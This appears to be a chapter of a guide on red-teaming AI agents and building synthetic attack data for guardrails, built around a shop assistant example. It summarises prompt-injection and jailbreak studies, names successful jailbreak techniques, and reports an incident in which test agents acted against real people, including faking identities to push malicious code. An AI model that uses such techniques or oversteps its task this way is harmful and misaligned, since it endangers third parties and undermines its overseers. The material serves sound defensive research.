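In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the team used early access to study the product's design and then attacked the released version. The team found two previously unknown flaws in the ordinary software around the model. At first the team thought the product's other protections would prevent attackers from exploiting them.

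The team then combined the two flaws with planted instructions that hijacked the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI does not say how many attempts the success rate is based on, so the result is better evidence that the attack was practical than that it would have worked half the time.

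Teams working separately might have dismissed each part of this attack. A conventional security tester could have rated the software flaws harmless, believing nobody could reach them, and a tester of the model might not have known the flaws existed. Similarly, the shop's security staff may not worry that the refund function accepts any account number, since only the assistant can call it. Its AI testers may tolerate a model that sometimes obeys planted emails because they assume the refund function checks the account. The two groups should go through the map together.

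The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with OpenAI on a different threat model over the same period. From May 2025, its testers tried to get past the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people misuse biology. They looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many harmful requests. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off its system for banning accounts, and could switch off individual protections so that they could test the others separately.

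Real attackers would have none of this help, so the institute's results cannot show how often attackers would succeed. The testers had extra access so that they could find faults quickly, and they sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some faults were in the classifiers, which OpenAI retrained. Others were in the product's configuration and let harmful text enter or leave without passing through moderation, so a better classifier would not have caught it. The shop's filter for abusive messages has the same weakness if it checks emails but not their attachments.

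By the end of this work, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation warnings. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI argues that in the public product, those warnings would probably get an attacker banned before the attack was ready. That argument depends on the ban system, which was off during the tests, so testers would have to check separately that it bans attackers in time.

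### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest public test of planted instructions, which measured something narrower than whether an agent does harm. Gray Swan ran the test as a competition with several AI developers and the British and American institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

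Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the attacker write one piece of the content it would read, such as an email or a product review. In most scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Dziemian and colleagues added the second requirement because users often read only the final reply. If the agent deleted a file but then told the user about the suspicious instruction, the attack did not count as a success.

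The published rates are therefore lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply also passed the judge in about 53 per cent of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5's reply passed in about 24 per cent of such cases, so its published rate of 0.5 per cent implies harmful action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts. Gemini's published rate was 17 times that of Opus, but Gemini took the harmful action only about 8 times as often. These comparisons are approximate because nine scenarios used only one of the two judges.

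Even the 16 per cent may be too low. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. They had little reason to submit an attempt if the response disclosed the agent's action, and the program never checked the actions in unsubmitted attempts.

Whether an attack must stay hidden to count as a success depends on the threat model. If a person approves each action after reading the agent's explanation, an attack that the agent reveals may do no harm. But the shop's assistant pays before it replies, so the money has gone even if the reply mentions it. Suppose the assistant told the customer that it had sent the refund to a new account in all but 9 of the 24 successful attacks. Under the competition's rule, the shop would report a success rate of 4.5 per cent instead of 12. It should report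 both figures, to show how often money leaves and how often that happens without the reply telling the customer.

Some other features of the competition raise its attack success rates, and others lower them. Attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers rarely have. The organisers also asked developers to turn off any filters outside the models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message. But the rates are averages that include attempts by beginners and failed experiments, and a determined attacker needs only one success. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 per cent of attempts but still failed at least once in 13 of the 37 main scenarios.

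A family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant in the competition, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. CAISI suggests that such attacks exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers should also limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do next. The shop's rule about paying only the original card is a simple limit of this kind.

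### Who bears the harm

StakeBench groups its 264 attacks by whether the victim is the user who sent the agent shopping, a seller, or the platform that runs the marketplace. Wang and colleagues ran each attack three times on each combination of agent program and model, for 3,168 runs in all, and recorded whether the attack succeeded and whether it disrupted the user's task.

| Victim of the planted instructions | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
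|---|---|---|
| User | 50% | 19% |
| Seller | 57–60% | 35–39% |

The ranges cover the two agent programs. Attacks on users succeeded slightly less often than attacks on sellers but were harder to notice, because the agent usually finished its task. For example, an agent might buy the right groceries but also disclose the user's address. A test that only checked whether the groceries arrived would count that run as a success for the agent.

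Even when a planted review steers the agent to a product that suits the user, a competing seller loses the sale and the marketplace's rankings become less trustworthy. StakeBench has no separate group of attacks for most harms to the platform, because nearly every attack on a user or seller also breaks one of the platform's rules.

Who the victim is matters to the shop partly because victims often report the problem. A customer whose refund has gone to a stranger will complain within days, but one whose address has leaked may never find out. If a planted email makes the assistant hand out goodwill vouchers, the shop loses money and nobody complains.

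An overall success rate would also hide differences that matter to the shop. Suppose 20 of 200 attacks succeed against each of two versions of the assistant, a success rate of 10 per cent. Against the first version, 18 attacks obtain vouchers and 2 obtain customers' addresses, while against the second, 4 obtain vouchers and 16 obtain addresses. The shop should release neither version until it has dealt with the address leaks, and it has much more work to do on the second.

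### Languages and kinds of task

Testers who write all their attacks in English may miss faults that affect customers who use other languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes from several countries and the European Commission jointly examined this problem in AI agents. They gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including French, Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the agents used simulated tools.

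Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were harmless requests that led the agent to a planted instruction. A third group involved no attacker. For example, the agent had to send information to someone whose name matched several contacts, and the safe response was to ask which one the user meant. The shop should test this too, because many of its customers share a name.

The larger model behaved acceptably in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14 to 35 per cent. Results were slightly better overall in English than in the other languages, but only for the larger model. No language was consistently safer or less safe across task types. Many of the differences between languages could be chance, because each model attempted each task only once and, with 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

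Graders could also fail an agent for refusing a harmless task or being unable to use its tools, so the low pass rates don't mean that the agents did harm in every case they failed. In the English-language tests, agents failed to carry out roughly 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A shop that copied this scoring should count harm, unnecessary refusal and technical failure separately, because each needs a different fix.

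Language also affected the judges. Two language models graded the agents' work, and people who spoke each language graded it independently. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the models disagreed with the people 23 and 28 per cent of the time on average, and were more lenient than the people in most languages. Disagreement tended to be highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If the shop used such a judge to compare languages, it could mistake the judge's errors for a difference in safety. The script that checks the accounts can grade refunds in any language, but the shop needs fluent speakers to grade advice.

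The shop can start with the languages its customers write in. The planted emails need translating, and the filters need testing in each language. A filter trained on English abuse may let equivalent abuse through in Polish, or block polite messages that it cannot interpret.

### Tests on the live internet

The joint exercise used imitation tools partly so that nothing the agents did could affect the outside world. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a test without this protection, a hacking challenge in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had real internet access so that they could download tools, and that the institute had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

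UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

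The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of their test environment. It made no difference to the maintainer that the agent was part of a test. Testing an agent on the live internet is already a kind of deployment, because its actions can affect people who never agreed to take part. This test was in one respect riskier than a normal release, because the institute had turned off filters that the public versions of such models have.

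The institute also lacked some protections that a careful operator would want after release, including monitoring of the agents as they worked. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and the institute discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour of understanding the problem.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). That figure does not estimate how often the model would do so in ordinary use, because the task was hard and a mistake in the instructions made it seem impossible in some runs. An agent also left public messages and account details that later agents found and used, so the runs affected one another. But the mistake in the instructions does not fully explain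 the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted out of scope even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

UK AISI says one cause was that nobody had told the agents to avoid contacting real people. Adding that instruction would be sensible, but there are reasons not to rely on it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

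These findings also matter for tests that use imitation tools. Seah and colleagues saw agents remark that they were in a simulation while carrying out a harmful task. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such results as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a test can use the same reasoning to justify harmful actions that are real.

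UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could then resume most of its testing. Its later post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns organisations against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access.

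A test of the shop's assistant could pay real money to a stranger or email a real customer, even though the assistant is not a hacking agent. The testers should therefore use a separate copy of the assistant, with invented customers and a payment service in test mode. All outgoing email should go to a mailbox the testers control. The copy can read saved pages from the courier's website instead of the live site. These substitutes make the test less realistic, so the testers should note each one beside the paths it affects.

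Before testing begins, every action on the map of inputs and actions needs either a harmless substitute or a limit. The Australian guidance also recommends passwords and access keys that expire quickly, and a rehearsal of the emergency shutdown. The shop can rehearse by stopping the assistant halfway through a batch of test refunds, then checking that no more payments go out and that staff can tell which customers it has already paid.

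## How synthetic attacks are made when there is no real attack traffic

The shop now has a safe copy of its assistant to attack, but it needs more attacks than its two testers can write by hand. Outsiders can reach 36 paths through the assistant, customers write in several languages, and training a filter for planted emails would take thousands of examples. A product already in use can collect examples from its attack traffic, the hostile part of what people and programs send it. Before release there is no such traffic, so the shop has to make synthetic adversarial data, meaning attack examples generated by models, built from templates or written by paid testers.

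The shop can use these examples to test the assistant or to train a guardrail. It needs separate examples for each purpose, because a guardrail usually does better on attacks it was trained on than on new ones.

### From forbidden outcomes to finished examples

Making synthetic attacks starts with a written list of outcomes that must never happen. The shop can take most of this list from the success criteria in its threat models. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from more than 150 published policies in fields such as finance, law and social media. A program collected the documents, and a language model helped extract more than 1,000 rules and group them into over 400 categories of risk.

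The list matters because a guardrail built for one set of rules can miss nearly all violations of another. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails and scored them by F1, which is high only when a guardrail catches most harmful examples and most of what it flags is harmful. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 62 to 66 out of 100 on social-media rules, but only 5 or 6 on rules drawn from the European Union's AI and data-protection laws.

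The next step is to write seeds, which are plain versions of each attack. Suppose the shop picks four forbidden outcomes and has a model write 50 seeds for each, 200 in all. Many commercial models refuse to write attacks, so developers use models with little or no safety training. A single model may also repeat the same few ideas. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Ant Group's SingGuard Team, 2026) therefore used 74 openly available models to produce training data for an agent guardrail. It defined 160 kinds of hostile request and gave every definition to every model, making up to 11,840 prompts that could each return several examples.

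The shop then varies the wording, language and context of its seeds. It can paraphrase a planted email, translate it, or spread it over a conversation that reveals its purpose gradually. Format can change the result. Kang and colleagues found that guardrails judged conversations more reliably than single requests, so testing only conversations would have overstated the guardrails' reliability. The SingGuard team covered 133 languages by translating every English example into Chinese and one other language. For half the examples, the other language was one of 11 widely used ones, and for the rest it was one of 120 less common ones. Ten versions of each seed would give the shop 2,000 attacks.

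Each attack also needs a near-copy that uses similar words for a harmless purpose. For an email that redirects a refund, the near-copy might be a message from a customer with an expired card, asking where the money will go. Without such examples, a filter could learn to block any message that mentions a refund and a new card. Kang and colleagues had a model rewrite each harmful example to keep the topic but comply with the rule. For SingGuard, models wrote both halves of each pair together. The shop now has 4,000 messages.

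Many of the generated messages will be nearly the same. Fifty copies of one idea add nothing to a test beyond the first copy, and they pull the attack success rate towards the result for that idea. The SingGuard team used a program to remove near-duplicates, but only within each group, attacks or harmless messages. Comparing attacks with harmless messages would have deleted the near-copies the team had just made. Suppose this step removes 900 of the shop's messages and leaves 3,100.

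The shop already has a provisional label for each message, because it knows what it asked the model to write. But models sometimes write a harmless message when asked for an attack, refuse, or repeat their instructions. SingGuard used a second model to label every training example, discarded those on which it disagreed with the first, and had a larger model check the rest. For its test sets, it kept an example only if at least four of seven models gave it the same label. With seven votes on a yes-or-no question, one side always has at least four, so this rule removes an example only if some model fails to give a usable answer. To drop doubtful cases, the shop could require six matching votes out of seven and have a person read a sample.

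Testers can also check an attack by running it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, kept an attack for their tests only if it drew a harmful answer from a model without safety training. They also removed rewritten attacks whose answers no longer resembled those to the original request, since the rewriting had probably changed the meaning. If the shop's checks remove another 700 messages, 2,400 are left, half of them attacks.

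Finally, developers set some attacks aside for testing. Holding out a whole family of attacks is better than choosing them at random, which would put versions of the same seed in both the training set and the test set. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques and transformations absent from the training data. The 2026 successor to their work, *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, instead ran some of its tests on attacks by red teamers whose work had never been used in training.

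The SingGuard team produced its training and test examples with the same kind of pipeline, though it used different templates for the test and removed test examples that resembled the training data. Its largest model scored an F1 of 97 on that test and 91 on 3,435 requests adapted from five public collections. The model caught nearly the same share of attacks in both (99 and 98 per cent), but the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of harmless requests in the team's own test and about a third of those in the other. The harmless requests in the second test were probably harder to classify than ordinary messages, because they came from collections built to study attacks, but the team could hardly have predicted so many false alarms from its own test.

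The shop can record what it has made in a coverage table.

| Forbidden outcome | Direct instruction | Posing as staff | Inside an attachment | Split over several emails (held out) | Harmless near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider receives a refund | 140 | 120 | 60 | 80 | 390 |
| A customer's address leaves the shop | 130 | 110 | 50 | 70 | 340 |
| The assistant saves a false note about a customer | 90 | 70 | 0 | 40 | 170 |
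| A customer is repaid for a parcel that arrived | 110 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 300 |

The testers can use the first three families while they adjust the assistant and its filters, but should save the 230 split attacks for the end. The shop should either fill the gap marked by the zero or report it as untested. The other cells only count examples, and the 140 emails in the first cell could all be variations on five ideas, so somebody should read a few from each cell.

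### Who or what writes the attacks

Synthetic attacks can come from a model working from a written policy, from a template, or from people. A template costs even less than a model, since a program can reuse one sentence with a thousand different names and order numbers. People cost much more. The bounty programme that Anthropic ran to test the filters of Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000 and received 113 reports, a little over $800 per report.

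An attacker model can also learn from the results of its attacks on a target, as Gray Swan's did with earlier Claude models. Kang and colleagues used a related method, in which software repeatedly revised the text added to a harmful request based on a guardrail's response. Most of the guardrails they tested remained vulnerable to it. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Source | Cost | Variety | Realism |
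|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Almost nothing per example | Low, since only the details change | Low, unless real attackers use the same template |
| Model prompted from a written policy | Low, mostly computing time and label checks | High in topic and wording, lower in method | Moderate; messages may be tidier than real ones |
| Attacker model adjusted to the target | Higher, because it needs many runs against the target | Often narrow, since it repeats what works | The text may look odd, but the weakness is real |
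| Paid human testers | Highest per example | High in method, low in number | Closest to a real attacker, though with different rewards |

The shop can combine human testers, models and templates. When a tester finds a new attack method, a model can apply it to every forbidden outcome and a template can fill in the order numbers. Sharma and colleagues similarly gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asked it to write new attacks.

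In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tried to make synthetic attacks more realistic. They work at JPMorgan Chase, which needed guardrails for two financial products. One model wrote attacks, guided by a definition of the forbidden behaviour and by real, harmless user queries. A second model compared a real query with a synthetic one, guessed which was synthetic, and explained why. A third used those explanations to improve the first model's instructions, and the cycle repeated.

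The researchers trained small filters on the results and tested them only on real queries that people had labelled. On prompt injection, with 467 safe queries and 114 unsafe ones, the filter had an average F1 of 92 out of 100. A filter trained on attacks the first model wrote in a single pass, without feedback, scored 86. The gain was larger for off-topic questions, from 45 to 66, but that filter was still weak. It classified 76 per cent of the 200 test queries correctly, while labelling every query safe would have been right for 77 per cent, because 154 of them were safe.

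The method also has a weakness. Every real query was harmless and every synthetic one was an attack, so the second model could tell them apart by harm alone. When Lakara and colleagues let that model's instructions evolve too, it began checking for harm instead of signs of artificial writing, so they kept its instructions fixed. A shop copying the method could also show the second model some harmless synthetic messages, so that harm would no longer distinguish synthetic messages from real ones.

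### Anthropic's classifiers and their written rules

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built the most thoroughly tested example of this approach. They wanted to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a developer cannot wait for real attackers to supply examples of such attempts.

The researchers started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals, and permits explanations of school chemistry and common medicines. A model without safety training wrote requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers then took the examples and made more by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known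 jailbreaks.

The team trained two filters on this material. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. The training data also included ordinary harmless text, which the team got from contractors rather than from users' conversations.

The list of permitted content helped the filter catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Including examples made from the list improved robustness by over 40 per cent. A filter that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a lenient cut-off to avoid blocking students, which lets more attacks through.

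But near-copies can be too close. Sharma and colleagues found that the "harmless" examples from their automated attack generator were so similar to forbidden content that they interfered with training, and they left that generator's output out of a later version. The shop has the same problem if its staff cannot agree whether a message is harmless. They should agree on a rule first or leave the message out.

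Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test of the later version of the filters on 10,000 synthetic attacks. The share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86 per cent without the filters to 4.4 per cent with them. The 86 per cent figure does not estimate how often real attackers succeeded, because the team had kept only attacks that worked on an unprotected model. The 4.4 per cent figure may be slightly too low, because the team chose the filters' cut-offs to catch as many attacks as possible in its collection of jailbreak attempts.

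The filters added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the share of conversations refused. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, that increase is about 19 refusals, too few to rule out chance. The filters affected chemistry questions more, blocking a further 3.4 per cent of those from users and 26 per cent of those in a difficult graduate-level test. At the shop, the same 0.38-point increase would mean 190 more refusals a day, many of them probably to customers with an honest reason to ask about a refund to a new card.

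### What human testers achieved

Anthropic ran its bounty programme on an earlier prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

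The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would be 22,000 of the shop's conversations a day. The version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate had a different constitution, and the bounty hunters never attacked it. Neither version was therefore shown to combine that resistance to jailbreaks with so few extra refusals.

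Some of the partial successes in the programme were failures of the judge, a language model that gave points for each expected detail. Testers could gain points by making the tested model write at length or by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless. One report that looked like a universal jailbreak came from a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) through after the filter had flagged an answer.

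In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a system guarded by the classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

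Participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader showed them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. Still, nobody could have predicted the outcome from the synthetic test's 4.4 per cent, because that figure is an average over thousands of separate attacks, while an attacker who finds one universal method can reuse it for every question.

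### The 2026 successor

Further human testing exposed two weaknesses in the first design. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a forbidden request into pieces, scattered them through a long harmless text, and had the model reassemble them. Others got the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". These tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a science test from 74 per cent to 32 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other.

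More synthetic examples would not have fully solved the second problem, because the user's message explains what "food flavorings" stands for, and a filter that reads only the answer misses that explanation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore kept the same kind of training data but used a single filter that reads both sides of the conversation. To save money, they later added a cheap first check before it. In the final version, that check reads signals from inside Claude as it writes and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the more expensive filter.

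Four versions were compared by their number of high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as one if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts by human testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
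| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final version had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on only one success in 198,000 attempts. At the first version's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The test conditions also differed, because Anthropic changed half of the questions and raised the rewards between rounds.

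Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Bounty hunters had not found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort. The lack of a universal jailbreak in the last round may therefore be due as much to who was testing as to the strength of the filter.

Refusals also fell, but the size of the drop depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 per cent in the original system to 0.05 per cent in the final one. Compared with the first version in the table, a newer build of the original design with a rate of 0.073 per cent, the drop is about 32 per cent. Either way, the effect on ordinary users is small. At the shop, a rate of 0.05 per cent would mean 25 refused conversations a day, and Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1 per cent.

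Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers still need regular human red teaming, because those who rely only on synthetic tests can tune their filter to a limited set of cases.

### What synthetic attacks do well

Synthetic data can cover harms for which real examples are too rare to collect. When the SingGuard team adapted the five public collections, it found only two usable examples of resource abuse, in which an attacker makes an agent waste computing power. The team's own models had produced more than 13,000 such examples for training. The shop's archive might contain three emails about a swollen battery, and a model could write 200 more, covering every language its customers use.

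This coverage is limited to the list of forbidden outcomes. SingGuard includes examples of all 185 kinds of risk it defines, but only risks visible in a single message, which leaves out 9 of the 17 threats in one of OWASP's lists for AI agents. A guardrail with the same limit would probably miss the attack that works through a saved note over two conversations.

Synthetic data also takes much less work to label. If 1 in 1,000 of the shop's conversations is hostile, its staff would have to read about 1.2 million real conversations, or 24 days' worth, to find as many attacks as the coverage table contains. Each synthetic message already comes with a label, so the staff only have to check it.

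The shop can send the same messages to every version of its assistant, which makes it easier to tell whether a change helped. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing for new weaknesses to specific types of attack, since a filter can improve overall but get worse against one type. If the refund policy changes, the shop can rewrite the rule and generate new examples the same day, without waiting for someone to break the new rule.

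Synthetic data can also keep strangers from reading customers' emails, if the shop chooses its seeds carefully. Lakara and colleagues got more realistic attacks by starting from real users' queries, but a model given real emails may copy a name or an address into its output. The shop could instead ask its support staff to write the harmless seeds, or remove personal details from old emails before giving them to a model.

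## Where synthetic attacks fall short of real ones

The shop now has 1,200 synthetic attacks and 1,200 harmless near-copies. It can use its results on them to predict how well real attackers will do only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare them with, so the evidence about how closely they match is mostly indirect.

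### Benchmarks and ordinary conversations

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, on separate measures of wording and meaning (scores of 0.18 and 0.19, against about 0.06).

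This comparison is a reason not to use AdvBench or HarmBench to estimate how often ordinary customers get harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how well the benchmarks represent attackers. The real queries came from ordinary use, and a set of attacks ought to look different from that. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks could be far from everyday conversation and still close to what attackers send.

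Kaur also makes an argument that doesn't depend on a measure of similarity. Suppose all 1,200 of the shop's attacks fail, but real attackers use a method the shop didn't test. Their success rate could then be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. To apply its result to real attackers, the shop has to assume some link between their attacks and its own, and it needs evidence for that assumption.

### Guardrails on unfamiliar attacks

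Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Every guardrail did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, classifying 91.0 per cent correctly, but got only 33.8 per cent of the new ones right. Another guardrail's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

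Chance cannot explain a drop of 57 points, since the margin of error on the new set is about 8 points. The larger number of harmless prompts in the public set (about 500, compared with 10 in the new set) doesn't explain it either, because Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90 per cent of the attacks in the public set.

The new prompts are a bigger problem. There are few of them, and Young concedes that they may favour attack styles expected to succeed. Some are not clearly attacks. In one published example, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a vendor database. In another, someone asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). An honest person could send either message. Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, so readers can't tell how many of the 145 prompts are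 this ambiguous.

The 33.8 per cent is therefore a poor predictor of how well Qwen3Guard would do against real attackers. The study is better evidence that a high score on public prompts may not carry over to prompts written in another style. Young suspects that some guardrails were trained on the public prompts, but could not prove it.

Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise. The drop in accuracy from public to new prompts is a poor measure of this, because the guardrail that lost only 6.5 points had classified just 56 per cent of the public prompts correctly. Accuracy on new prompts is more useful, but the set must include enough harmless prompts, since a filter that blocked everything would have scored 93 per cent on Young's new set.

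The study also included jailbreaks from real use in 2022 and 2023. The guardrails misclassified 57 per cent of these on average, compared with 9 to 28 per cent of prompts across the categories of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. This suggests that real attacks are harder to catch, but the two sets also differ in technique, as the benchmark prompts mostly make harmful requests openly and the real ones use tricks such as role-play.

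*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a similar but smaller effect with far more data. Fomin trained attack detectors on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, using signals from inside four language models. One detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.6 per cent of the time when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2 per cent. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

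Part of the reason is that 11 of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts. A detector that recognised the style of such a dataset could label its prompts correctly without learning anything about attacks. Fomin showed that a classifier could identify the dataset up to 96.6 per cent of the time. But detectors also did worse on unfamiliar datasets that contained both attacks and harmless prompts.

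The shop could easily create the same problem if its support staff write the harmless messages and a model writes the attacks. A filter may then learn to tell staff writing from model writing, so it would do well in testing but miss an attack that a person typed in a hurry. Changing the format of a text can also cause errors. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on text wrapped in computer code or padded with other material, and found that these changes mainly produce false alarms on harmless text.

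### What real attackers do differently

Real attackers can change an attack that fails, whereas the shop's 1,200 synthetic attacks stay the same no matter which ones it blocks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, apparently linked to the Russian state, whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If the malware had been detected, the agents rebuilt it until it went undetected. The same approach could work on any filter whose decisions an attacker can see. A customer asking for a false refund gets an answer every time, while the sender of a planted email usually sees nothing.

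Real attackers can also spread an attack over many conversations and accounts. The shop's set includes 230 attacks split over several emails, but each belongs to a single case. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines attacks in which each answer is acceptable alone and the harm comes from combining them. A monitor that sees the whole history may catch such an attack, but the attacker can use accounts that appear unrelated. A fraudster could use one account to learn what proof the shop wants for a lost parcel, a second to learn which claims go to staff, and a third to make the claim. Attackers can also use someone else's access. Anthropic found an attacker who used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

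Criminals also have reason to prefer the easiest method that works. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Most of the instructions Google found were unsophisticated, such as pranks and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but Google saw little sign of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. The report suggests that attackers had found those methods difficult and unreliable.

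A test set full of ingenious attacks can make a filter look worse than it would be against today's attackers. That may change, since malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more sophisticated. For some frauds, it may be easier to bypass the assistant, as when a dishonest customer asks their bank to reverse the payment.

Finally, people plant instructions for reasons a test designer may not have listed. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions. The table shows the instructions' aims, with some instructions counted under more than one.

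| Aim | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether the reader is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the system's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
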